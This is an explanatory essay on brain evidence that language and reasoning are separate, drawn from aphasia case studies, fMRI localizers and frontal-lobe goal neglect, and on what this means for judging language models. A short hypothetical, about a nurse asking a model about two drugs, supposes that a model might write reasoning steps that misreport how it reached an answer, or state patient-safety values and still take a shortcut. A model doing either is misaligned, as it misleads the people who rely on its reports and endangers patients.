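# What the Separation of Language and Thought in the Brain Implies about Reasoning and Values in Language Models

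## Why might fluent language mislead us about a mind?

In the human brain, the areas that handle language are largely distinct from the areas that handle reasoning, planning and understanding other people. Neuroscientists base this view on brain scans of healthy people and studies of people with brain damage. The finding is now also relevant to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write fluently on almost any subject. Readers of fluent text tend to assume that a thinking mind wrote it. If language and thought can be separate in people, we need to check that assumption for machines.

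In daily life, we can usually infer people's knowledge, reasoning and goals from what they say. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with everyday sentences. Someone who remarks that not all birds can fly knows something about birds. Someone who tells a teenager "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" has combined a fact with a rule to draw a conclusion, and someone who asks for a ride wants to get somewhere. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) concludes that language and reasoning develop in parallel in a typical child, which is why these inferences are reliable. But fluent language stops being good evidence of thought once something can produce it in another way.

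Alan Turing built on the same habit in 1950, when he proposed testing a machine by having a judge converse with it and with a person, then say which was which. In the 1960s, some people credited even Eliza, a very basic chatbot, with intelligence and intentions. Mahowald and colleagues describe two fallacies that treat language and thought as one ability. The first is to infer that a system that is good at language is also good at thought. The second is to infer that a system that reasons badly must also be a poor model of language.

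### The language network and its neighbours

The language network is a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond selectively when a person understands or produces language. Researchers find it in each person with a short reading task called a localizer. The person lies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and reads strings of twelve items, one at a time, at about two per second. Some strings are sentences, such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", from *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. Others are lists of pronounceable nonwords, such as one that begins "U bizby acworrily midaral". Both kinds require the person to look at letters and watch for a picture that signals them to press a button, but only the sentences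 have word meanings to retrieve and grammar to work out. When researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences, they are left mostly with activity in the areas that do those two jobs.

Researchers locate the language areas separately in each person because their positions vary slightly between people. If researchers average many brains, one person's language area can overlap with another person's area for something else, making the two look like a single area that does both. To avoid this, they mark out broad zones where language areas usually fall. Within each zone, they select the 10% of voxels (the small cubes that make up the scan) that respond most strongly to sentences in that person. They can then give the same person a sum or a piece of computer code and see whether those voxels respond.

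The brain's language network responds to speech, print and sign, and it is active when people speak or write. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to nonwords. It is largely "silent", in the words of Fedorenko and colleagues, when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, read code or think about other people's mental states.

Researchers disagree about how far the language network extends. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a compact core. A published reply, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), rejects the idea of a small, fixed set of regions, and *Redefining language networks* (Forkel and Hagoort, 2024) argues that language depends on interactions across widespread cortical and subcortical areas and the fibres that join them. *The Extended Language Network* (Wolna,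 Wright and colleagues, 2026) partly supports both sides. It reports scans of 772 people that revealed 17 further areas that respond to both written and spoken language, including some in the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Most of these areas are selective for language, yet the whole extended network takes up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. However far the network extends, a patient who has lost language but can still do algebra is evidence of a separation between language and thought.

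Two other networks support much of what people ordinarily call thinking. The multiple demand network consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. To find it, Wolna and colleagues had people remember which squares had flashed on a grid of twelve. In the easy version four squares flashed, one at a time, and in the hard version eight flashed, two at a time. Areas that are more active during the hard version belong to the network, which mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems also engage. Patients with more damage to this network tend to do worse on standard tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

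Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, also has a brain network. The localizer for this network compares two kinds of story. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* gives examples of both. In one, John tells Emily that his car is a Porsche when it is a Ford, and Emily, who knows nothing about cars, believes him. The reader is asked what Emily thinks she is looking at when she sees the car. In the other, somebody photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down before the film is developed. The reader is asked what the photograph shows. Both stories are told in words and require the reader to keep track of something that doesn't match reality, but only Emily's involves a mind.

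### What scans and injuries can each show

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on that area, since activity may accompany a process without contributing to it. Damage gives stronger evidence of dependence. If a stroke destroys an area and the patient loses an ability, the ability probably depended on that area.

Studies of brain damage can show only what a brain region probably does, because researchers can't assign strokes at random. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, point out that a patient may have had undetected problems before the injury, and that the brain adapts afterwards. They also stress that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. For example, a person with aphasia (the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage) who still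 solves equations might be using a different brain system, even if most people use a language area. Scans of healthy people help to address this possibility, because their language areas are quiet during the same kind of task, which suggests that most people don't use those areas for it.

Losing one ability while keeping another doesn't necessarily show that the two depend on separate systems. Suppose a man can no longer follow a sentence but can still do long division. Language and arithmetic might share one system, with language failing first because it demands more of that system. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber raised this problem in 1955 and proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. If someone else speaks normally but cannot do long division, the greater difficulty of language no longer explains both cases. This pair of opposite patterns is called a double dissociation.

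*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) retells a classic example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient H.M. could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The theory of the day held that every memory passes through a short-term store on its way to the long-term one, so H.M. seemed to have lost only the later stage. Another patient, K.F., had a severe head injury and could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. The theory implied that this was impossible, and psychologists moved towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

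Fedorenko and colleagues gather evidence that brain damage can impair language or thought without impairing the other. Some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. Other people keep full command of language after brain damage but struggle to reason or solve problems.

Even so, a double dissociation is evidence for separate systems, not proof of them. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn. For example, two tasks might use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees, so that partial damage to one component mostly impairs one task and partial damage to the other mostly impairs the other. He also cites a counterexample from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a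 double dissociation, but nobody would say that each patch of the field has its own faculty. *Commentary on Thomas* adds that single, integrated artificial networks offer rival explanations for several double dissociations that researchers had attributed to separate modules. The same caution applies to language models, which are also artificial networks.

### Two kinds of competence in a language model

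A language model acquires its fluency in two stages. In pretraining, developers give it a stretch of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They compare the prediction with the token that came next and adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. They repeat this across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that receive a high score. The score may come from people's judgements of which answer is better or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Infants draw inferences and solve simple problems before they can talk, whereas a language model gets most of whatever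 it knows from text.

Mahowald and colleagues divide competence in a language into two parts so that each can be judged separately. Formal competence is command of the language's words, grammar and patterns. It includes making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer "bedroom" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and handling oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" goes with a plural. Functional competence is the reasoning, knowledge and social understanding needed to use language to get things done.

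"You're 15, you can't go to a bar" depends on both grammar and reasoning, and a small change can break one without affecting the other. "You're 15, you can't goes to a bar" is ungrammatical, but the reasoning is intact. If the age is changed instead, "You're 45, you can't go to a bar" is still grammatical, but the conclusion no longer follows. Mahowald and colleagues quote a similar error, of a kind language models have made, in which both sentences are grammatical but don't make sense together: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

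In 2024 they judged that the models of that time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. They did not argue that text could never teach functional competence, since people also learn so much through language. Some evidence suggests that models acquire the two kinds of competence at different times. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* follows a model through pretraining and finds that it begins to write well-formed prose between about 5 and 13 billion tokens, while its scores on school mathematics, world knowledge and common sense show no similar jump. Fluency alone would have been a poor guide to that model's other abilities. These findings do not settle whether a model uses separate mechanisms for the two, as the brain does, a question that *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language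 models?* (2025) examines.

### From what a model writes to what it pursues

Functional competence does not cover what a system is trying to bring about. A goal, here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards when circumstances change. A value is a standing priority that settles choices between outcomes across many situations, as when a person puts honesty ahead of convenience both on a tax form and with a friend. Agency is the capacity to choose actions for their expected effect on a goal. None of these definitions requires the system to feel anything.

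A system can also reason without having a lasting goal, or have a goal without reasoning. Imagine a program that plans a city's bus routes. On Monday an official asks it to cut costs, and it correctly works out which routes to merge and what delays will follow. On Tuesday a different official asks for the shortest possible waits, whatever the expense, and it undoes Monday's plan just as competently. It does nothing between requests to protect either plan. Its goals come from the officials and last only as long as each task. A thermostat, by contrast, has a goal in the thin sense that it keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, but it does no reasoning. It also lacks agency, because it doesn't consider what its actions will lead to.

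Now suppose a nurse asks a language model whether a patient may take two drugs together. The model gives a clear answer, sets out its reasoning in steps, and adds that patient safety comes before convenience. The nurse could draw three inferences from that text:

1. From fluent text to understanding: the model grasps how the drugs interact, and would still be right if the wording or the patient changed.
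2. From written reasoning to actual reasoning: the steps on the screen are the ones that produced the answer. The model might instead have reached the answer in some other way and written steps to fit.
3. From stated values to goals: the model would protect patients if it were placing the ward's drug orders itself and a shortcut would finish the job sooner.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A model could understand the drugs but misreport how it reached its answer, or it could report its steps accurately and still take the shortcut.

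## Can people reason, plan and understand others without language?

Two men with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., provide some of the clearest evidence that an adult can reason without much language (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*). S.A. lost most of his language at about 45, when an infection inside his skull led to further damage from a disrupted blood supply, and he was tested at 78. G.S. had a stroke at 48 and was tested at 50. Both have extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas that usually contain the language network. Neither can reliably work out who splashed whom from a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar gives the answer because divers and dolphins can both splash.

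### Finding a rule without words

To test reasoning without using sentences, Kean and colleagues showed each person a short list of digits and a second list that a hidden rule had produced from the first. The person then saw a new list, wrote down what the rule would turn it into, and learned whether the answer was right. One rule added 2 to every number, another removed repeated numbers, and another moved the first three numbers to the end.

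In one item, the rule turns 5 7 into 7 5 7. At least three rules would do that:

- Copy the last number to the front.
- Copy the largest number to the front.
- Write the list backwards, then forwards again without repeating the first number.

A second example, in which 6 8 becomes 8 6 8, fits all three rules. The list 8 6 3 separates them, because the first rule gives 3 8 6 3, the second gives 8 8 6 3 and the third gives 3 6 8 6 3, which is the right answer. Anyone who had settled on the first or second rule would have to replace it with one that fitted every example so far. Reasoning from examples to a general rule is called induction.

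S.A. solved 19 of the 25 rules he attempted, and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Forty people of similar age without brain damage attempted ten rules each, and neither man's score differed significantly from theirs. Comparing one person with a small group can miss a modest deficit, but luck is very unlikely to explain finding 19 hidden rules. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the men could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found.

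Both men also took a standard test of matrix reasoning, in which a person picks the missing shape in a pattern. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. Those scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which would put them ahead of roughly 99% and 96% of their peers.

The men did not attempt the syllogisms that Kean and colleagues gave to healthy volunteers, because syllogisms are made of sentences. A syllogism tests deduction, or working out what must follow from given premises. Matrix puzzles require some deduction to rule out wrong options, but they also require induction to find the pattern. The results from S.A. and G.S. therefore don't show that deduction on its own survives the loss of language.

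The study also had only two patients. Kean and colleagues explain that such profound aphasia is rare, and that people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with what remains of their language network. Two cases are enough to challenge the claim that reasoning requires intact grammar, since one genuine exception would refute it. But they can't show how often reasoning survives, and these two men may have been unusually good at puzzles before they fell ill.

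### What healthy brains do during the same tasks

Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults, of whom 17 did the number lists, 17 the matrix puzzles and 23 the syllogisms. They located each person's language network with the sentence-and-nonword task, then checked whether that network became more active when the reasoning got harder.

For the number lists, they compared the time people spent searching for a rule with the time after a diagram had revealed it, when they only had to apply it. For the syllogisms, they compared two forms of argument. Both might begin with the premise that if a block is large, it can't be yellow. The easy form adds that the block is large and concludes that it isn't yellow. The hard form adds that the block is yellow and concludes that it isn't large, which requires reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false condition.

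The signal in the language network was 1.55 percentage points higher for sentences than for nonwords. It was only 0.26 points higher when people searched for a rule than when they applied one. Hard matrix puzzles raised it by 0.15 points over easy ones, a difference that could have been due to chance, and hard syllogisms made essentially no difference.

The response to rule-finding was small but statistically reliable, so the paper's summary that the language network "is not engaged during logical reasoning" is slightly too strong. Some volunteers may have silently named the numbers or put a tentative rule into words. Even so, the network was no more active during rule-finding than when people read nonwords. S.A. and G.S. found the rules even though much of their language network had been destroyed, so its activity in the volunteers was probably not essential to the task.

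The syllogism result shows only that the language network is not more active when deduction gets harder. The network was strongly active during both the easy and the hard versions, as expected when people read sentences. Comparing the two versions removes everything they share, including the simple deduction in the easy one, so the network could still contribute to the simplest steps. Kean and colleagues found the same result with syllogisms that used invented words, such as "If the tep is ag".

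Researchers can study deduction without sentences in healthy people. *Seeing inferences* describes brain activity in people who watched scenes and worked out by elimination what must be true. The areas active during the elimination closely resembled those involved in verbal reasoning. The paper's preferred explanation is that people turn both scenes and sentences into a common logical form, rather than translating the scenes into words.

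The multiple demand network became more active when people searched for number rules and solved hard matrix puzzles, but not when they solved hard syllogisms, which activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Reasoning therefore seems to depend on several systems, and a person could lose one kind of reasoning while keeping another.

### Arithmetic, events and other people's beliefs

Rosemary Varley, one of Kean's co-authors, has published studies of reasoning in severe aphasia for more than 25 years, several of which Fedorenko and colleagues summarise. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported that patients with severe grammatical difficulties did as well as healthy people on a range of numerical tasks. A 2007 paper described a man with severe aphasia who could still do algebra. A patient described in 2000 had little grammar but could reason about causes and other people's beliefs.

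The results for causal reasoning are more mixed than those for arithmetic. In one early study, two people with aphasia had to arrange pictures to tell a story, and one of them did badly. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, by Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), describes this result in its review of the field and argues that language supports reasoning.

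In 2006 a different research group, Apperly and colleagues, reported that a patient with severely impaired grammar passed tests of understanding other people's false beliefs, both first-order and second-order. A first-order test asks what someone wrongly believes, as when Emily takes John's Ford for a Porsche. A second-order test asks what one person believes about another's belief. If Emily then reads the badge on the car without John noticing, she knows it is a Ford, but John still thinks that she thinks it is a Porsche. Baldo and colleagues point out that the same patient did very badly on tests of problem-solving, so understanding other people can survive when other kinds of thinking do not.

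*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people need language to understand who is doing what to whom. The drawings came in pairs, such as a police officer arresting a criminal and a criminal arresting a police officer. Both drawings show the same two figures, so a person has to understand who is acting on whom to tell which event is plausible.

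Ivanova and colleagues gave the drawings to S.A., then aged 68, and to P.R., a man of 70. Both had global aphasia, which severely impairs the ability to speak and understand language. In one task, the men judged whether the event in each drawing was plausible. In another, they saw the same drawings with a sentence underneath and judged whether the sentence matched. The table shows their scores alongside their results on other tests.

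| Test | S.A. | P.R. | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to a picture | 60 of 66 | 61 of 66 | Guessing: 16.5 |
| Name a picture aloud | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | |
| Understand spoken sentences like "the man kills the lion" | 49 of 100 | 38 of 100 | Guessing: 50 |
| Match a sentence to a drawing of an event | 60.8% | 46.4% | Healthy people: 98.3% |
| Judge whether the drawn event is plausible | 91.0% | 84.6% | Healthy people: 95.7% |
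| Solve visual pattern puzzles (Raven's Coloured Matrices) | 36 of 36 | 34 of 36 | Maximum: 36 |

Both men understood most of the drawings but struggled with sentences about the same events. P.R. scored well below the healthy group on the drawings, so his understanding was good but not normal. The table also shows that neither man had lost all language. They recognised most single words, though they could say almost nothing and make little use of grammar.

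Ivanova and colleagues showed the drawings to 21 healthy adults in a scanner. The language network responded more when people judged whether an event was plausible than when they judged which way the drawing was moving across the screen. This result doesn't fit Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that judgements about events leave the network largely inactive. But S.A. and P.R. did well on the task despite having lost most of the network, so the task doesn't seem to require it.

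The evidence that Fedorenko and colleagues cite on reading computer code and thinking about other minds comes mostly from brain scans. Reading code, for example, draws mainly on the multiple demand network. One of the studies they cite found that activity in the language and theory of mind networks rises and falls together while people follow language, though the two networks do different jobs. This makes sense, since a listener usually has to work out both what a sentence means and why the speaker said it.

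Many of these papers study the same few patients, so they are not independent confirmations. S.A. took part in both the 2021 and the 2026 studies, and Kean and colleagues thank him for contributing to neuroscience over more than three decades. Varley is also an author of most of the patient studies described here. The repeated testing does let researchers know S.A.'s abilities in unusual detail and compare many kinds of thinking in one person.

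### Planning

Planning means working out a sequence of actions before taking them. There is much less evidence that planning survives severe aphasia than that logic or arithmetic does. Fedorenko and colleagues state that some patients can still plan, but they cite only a 1980 paper by Lecours and Joanette on paroxysmal aphasia, in which a person's language fails during temporary attacks. S.A.'s condition was different because his language never came back.

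Psychologists often test planning with the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Some moves take a disc away from its final position, so a player who only looks one step ahead gets stuck. *Disorders in executive control functions among aphasic and other brain-damaged patients* (1990) describes a study in which 22 people with aphasia, 19 people with right-hemisphere damage and 49 healthy people took this test and three others. Among the people with aphasia, those with frontal lobe damage did worse across the four tests. The people with right-hemisphere damage, who didn't have aphasia, did worse still.

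That pattern suggests the location of the damage mattered more than the loss of language. But the tests were visual and spatial, which may have made them especially hard for people with right-hemisphere damage. The study also doesn't show that people with aphasia as severe as S.A.'s can plan normally. People with aphasia after a stroke often have problems with executive functions, the abilities used to plan and control actions, as Schumacher, Halai and Lambon Ralph note in *Assessing executive functions in post-stroke aphasia*.

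In 2010 Varley and other researchers tested five people with aphasia on a navigation task that required them to combine spatial information with a landmark. Earlier work had suggested that people need language to do this. The researchers concluded that language was not critical, although it probably helped.

Everyday observations provide some evidence that people can plan without language. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that people with aphasia may still play chess or manage the family's finances, both of which involve planning. These observations weren't controlled tests, and they don't establish how severe each person's aphasia was. A direct test would be to give tower puzzles or realistic errands to several people whose language is as impaired as S.A.'s and compare their plans with those of healthy people.

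### When language and reasoning fail together

Baldo and colleagues studied groups of stroke patients instead of individual cases, and found that patients with worse language tended to reason worse. One experiment used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the person has to match each card to one of four key cards by the number, shape or colour of the symbols. The examiner doesn't explain the rule, says only whether each match is correct, and changes the rule without warning once the person has had time to learn it.

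The experiment included 81 people with damage to the left hemisphere. The 46 with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six possible sorts, while the 35 without aphasia averaged 4.4. People with worse comprehension tended to sort worse, with a correlation of 0.46. Seven people had Wernicke's aphasia or a similar type, which makes it hard to understand language and to produce meaningful language. None of the seven completed more than one sort.

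In another experiment, 60 people put pictures in order to tell a story, which requires reasoning, and pointed out what was missing from a drawing, which requires less. On the story task, people with aphasia scored 35% on average and those without it scored 61%. On the missing-part task the averages were 49% and 69%, but this difference was not significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damage. Baldo and colleagues concluded that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gaps before adjustment were similar, at 26 and 20 points, and a larger share of people with aphasia were clearly impaired on the missing-part task than on the story task.

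Kean and colleagues attribute the correlations to how strokes damage the brain. Language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so a single stroke can damage both. Suppose one patient's stroke damages only language areas, while another's is larger and also damages part of the multiple demand network. The patient with the larger stroke will probably do worse on both language and card-sorting tests. Across many such patients, the two scores will be correlated even if neither ability depends on the other.

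Baldo and colleagues did adjust for the size of the damage, which averaged 126 cubic centimetres in the card-sorting patients with aphasia and 35 in those without. But two injuries of the same size can affect different areas, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Their earlier study offers a better reply, because it linked errors on the harder matrix puzzles to damage in a part of the left temporal lobe that is important for language. If damage to neighbouring areas fully explained the errors, one might expect them to be linked to damage elsewhere. Yet S.A. and G.S. both have large injuries to the left temporal lobe and scored far above average on matrix puzzles. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that language and reasoning may rely on separate networks that overlap.

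Baldo and colleagues also argue that researchers have been testing the wrong patients. People such as S.A. have lost grammar, but they can match words to pictures far better than chance. Baldo and colleagues reserve "severe aphasia" for people who can't do even that and can't produce meaningful language, as in chronic Wernicke's aphasia. They searched their own records for people with language this poor who still reasoned well, and found none on the card test. On the story task, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70%, which they classed as moderately impaired, although it was double the average for people with aphasia.

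This objection has force because the scores of S.A. and P.R. show that a person can reason without usable grammar, but not after losing the meanings of words. Baldo and colleagues accept the point about grammar, and many patients in their studies who had lost mainly grammar did well on the reasoning tasks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the role of words in reasoning, including words used silently.

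It is hard to settle this question by testing people who understand even less language, since a low score may mean only that they misunderstood the task. In the card test, nobody is told the rule, but people still have to understand that there is one. *Under pressure*, a study of people with aphasia after a stroke, points out that even matrix puzzles, which contain no words, normally come with spoken instructions. Baldo and colleagues reply that almost all their patients understood the task, because they completed at least one sort or solved the first items. That makes total confusion unlikely, but a partial misunderstanding could still lower a score. A high score is easier to interpret, because someone who solves 39 of 40 hidden rules must have understood the task.

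### Talking to oneself

Most people have noticed themselves thinking in words. If this inner speech helps them reason, then blocking it should make their reasoning worse, and researchers can test this in healthy volunteers. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* explains the method with a study of colour. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers are better at telling two blues apart when the colours fall on opposite sides of that boundary. They lost this advantage when they did a second task that used language at the same time. If an equally demanding task without language doesn't remove the advantage, then the words themselves were probably helping.

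Baldo and colleagues cite similar results for reasoning. Repeating nonsense syllables disrupts people's problem solving much more than tapping a rhythm does. In another study, older adults did better on matrix puzzles when they thought aloud. These experiments have an advantage over studies of stroke patients because the researchers assign the tasks and the participants have no brain damage to complicate the results.

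It is hard to know what the talking disrupts. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares it to using a phone while driving, which can impair a driver as much as being drunk, even though people don't use language to steer. Kean and colleagues say a convincing experiment would need verbal and non-verbal tasks that are equally difficult, and the verbal task would have to impair reasoning reliably more. The non-verbal task would also have to be shown to impair something else, since otherwise it may be too weak. They add that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, which are separate from the network that handles grammar and word meanings. An experiment could therefore show that people use the sounds of speech to hold something in memory without showing that they reason in sentences.

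Researchers also use so many versions of the task that choosing a suitable one is not straightforward, according to *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*. These experiments do support the idea that talking to oneself can help. In one study, people who had to repeat speech while judging another person's belief did worse than usual but still better than chance.

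Reports from people with aphasia about their inner speech are also suggestive. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor described a "dramatic silence" in her head after a stroke and had difficulty thinking problems through, although she could still think in pictures. In another study, 82% of a group whose main difficulty was producing words said they could hear the right word in their heads but couldn't say it. Baldo and colleagues speculate that this inner speech explains why such people often reason well. That explanation would be harder to apply to S.A., who could match many words to pictures but couldn't use the grammar needed to form an inner argument. He might still have used single words as labels, which no test described here rules out.

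Baldo and colleagues describe research in which inner speech helped European Americans with reasoning puzzles but hindered East Asian Americans on some of them. This difference is easier to explain if inner speech is one of several reasoning strategies than if all reasoning consists of inner speech.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that separate brain networks don't prove that language has no effect on thought. For example, hearing a word can help a person notice an object that would otherwise be invisible to them, even though seeing is not a form of language. They also cite evidence that people with aphasia find it hard to attend to a single feature, such as the redness that cherries and bricks share. However, they accept that adults with aphasia show no pronounced loss in understanding other people's beliefs, and they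 suggest that language matters more when children are first learning about minds.

Kean and colleagues agree that the networks constantly interact. They suggest that a person may use words to store a partial result, as they might jot down a figure or draw a diagram, while another system does the reasoning. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles imply, since both accept that language can help with thinking and neither claims that thinking has to take place in sentences.

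### Does "language" mean the same thing to both sides?

Watumull (2024) rejects the separation of language and thought altogether in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues. He holds that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to talk to themselves. His main argument relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Some people know a language well but can't read it, and their inability to read isn't evidence that they lack the knowledge. Watumull argues that tests of aphasia likewise show what patients can do with language, and that the underlying knowledge might still be there, structuring their thoughts.

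The reading example works because a person who can't read can still show knowledge of the language by speaking and listening. S.A. and P.R. had severe trouble with sentences in every way Ivanova and colleagues tested them, in both speech and writing. Asked whether written sentences were grammatical, P.R. got 21 of 40 right and S.A. got 26, where guessing would give 20. S.A.'s score is weak evidence of a little surviving knowledge. Much more may survive but be unavailable for speech, writing, comprehension or judgement, but anyone proposing this would have to explain how to detect it and why it remains available for number puzzles alone.

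Watumull also argues that people may have inner speech without noticing it. He says Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that an inner voice isn't necessary for thinking because only some people report having one. He replies that a process can shape thought without being conscious. This is a fair criticism of an argument that relies only on what people report, but it does not explain how patients reason after extensive damage to the brain areas that process words and grammar. Watumull is unlikely to accept evidence from these patients, since he writes that "no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify" what introspection reveals about putting thoughts into words.

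The deeper disagreement is over the definition of language. Watumull defines it broadly, as any system that builds structured expressions out of symbols such as words, musical notes or numbers. Fedorenko and colleagues define it as the ability to produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words. When S.A. worked out how one list of digits became another, he was using language only in Watumull's sense. Watumull calls his broader system a "language of thought", and Kean and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible format of reasoning that is distinct from any natural language. They regard a system of mental programs built from symbols as one promising candidate, alongside theories in which people reason with mental images or with templates from past experience. Their results do not show which of these theories is correct.

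For adults who learned language in the usual way, the patient studies refute the claim that all reasoning depends on working grammar. The evidence is strongest for arithmetic, visual patterns and finding rules, where patients matched or exceeded healthy people. It is also good for understanding what others believe, though it comes from very few patients. The evidence for deduction on its own comes mainly from brain scans, and nobody has yet done the decisive tests for planning. S.A. had spoken English for about four decades before his illness, so his case doesn't show whether he would have learned to reason so well without language.

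## Can people speak well while judgement and conduct fail?

S.A. and G.S. could find hidden rules despite having very little grammar. Damage to the multiple demand network can do the opposite, leaving people's speech normal but making new problems harder for them to solve. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with lasting brain injuries but no obvious aphasia.

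The researchers could not map a patient's own networks in tissue the injury had destroyed, so they estimated how much of each network the patient had lost. They used scans of 63 healthy people to map the probability that each point in the brain belongs to the multiple demand network, and scans of 220 to do the same for the language network. They then laid each patient's injury over both maps and added up the probabilities inside it. To estimate how far the patient's fluid intelligence had fallen, they compared scores on two puzzle tests with the scores expected for someone of that age and reading ability.

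Fluid intelligence had fallen further in people with more damage to the multiple demand network (a correlation of -0.30), but it was unrelated to damage in the language network (0.04). In a language task, people had a minute to say as many words as they could beginning with a given letter. Those with more damage to the language network tended to produce fewer words (-0.28), while damage to the multiple demand network did not predict a lower score. This double dissociation across a whole group supports Kean and colleagues' explanation of why language and reasoning often fail together after a stroke, because it separates the effects of two networks that lie side by side.

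A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between patients, so how well someone solves puzzles after an injury depends largely on other things. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a larger study of 227 patients, found that only those with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on matrix puzzles, and that damage on the right had the greater effect. The parietal part of the multiple demand network may therefore matter less than Woolgar and colleagues suggest. But right-sided damage usually spares language, so the result still fits the idea that language and puzzle-solving are separate abilities.

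The loss can be easy to miss in an individual. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, tested three people with large frontal injuries who had IQs of 126 to 130 on the Wechsler scale, which averages many subtests. They scored an average of 30 points lower on a test made up entirely of unfamiliar visual puzzles.

### Knowing a rule without following it

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes can say what they are supposed to do but don't do it. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not raise it. Baddeley described a man who began cutting a piece of string after being asked to wait. When someone pointed this out, he said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it," and carried on cutting.

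Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call it goal neglect when a person disregards a requirement despite having understood and remembered it. Such lapses were hard to study because they came and went, so the researchers designed a task to produce them more often.

In this task, pairs of letters or numbers flash up side by side in the middle of a screen, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. At the start, the person is told to watch the left or the right side and to read aloud any letters that appear there, ignoring the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears, followed by three more pairs. A plus means the person should watch the right side for those pairs, and a minus means the left. On half the trials, the person has to switch sides.

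Duncan and Baddeley gave the task to 90 healthy adults. Before starting, each person had to explain what the plus and minus signs meant. The words PLUS and MINUS stayed on the matching sides of the table throughout. Even so, 15 people ignored the sign for the whole first block of 12 trials, and 14 of them kept watching the side they had started on. When the experimenter asked afterwards, all 15 stated the rule correctly.

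Some of these people could switch sides. After the experimenter asked them about the rule again, seven of the 15 began to follow it and kept to it for the rest of the session. In a group of 41 people in their sixties, everyone who had failed eventually succeeded after the experimenter pointed out each mistake.

Five of seven people with head injuries mainly affecting the frontal lobes also ignored the sign, compared with about one in six of the healthy adults. Seven patients is a small group, but the results for healthy people support the same conclusion. In the older group, failure on the task correlated with errors on the visual puzzle test (0.54) and, less strongly, with reading comprehension (0.39), but was almost unrelated to vocabulary scores (0.05).

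Some apparent neglect is ordinary forgetting. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, taught 88 people two tasks with five rules each and counted a rule as neglected if a person got fewer than a quarter of its trials right. By that measure, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of those cases they could still state the rule at the end, so they knew but failed to follow nearly a fifth of all the rules. The correlation with fluid intelligence was 0.57 with or without the forgotten rules.

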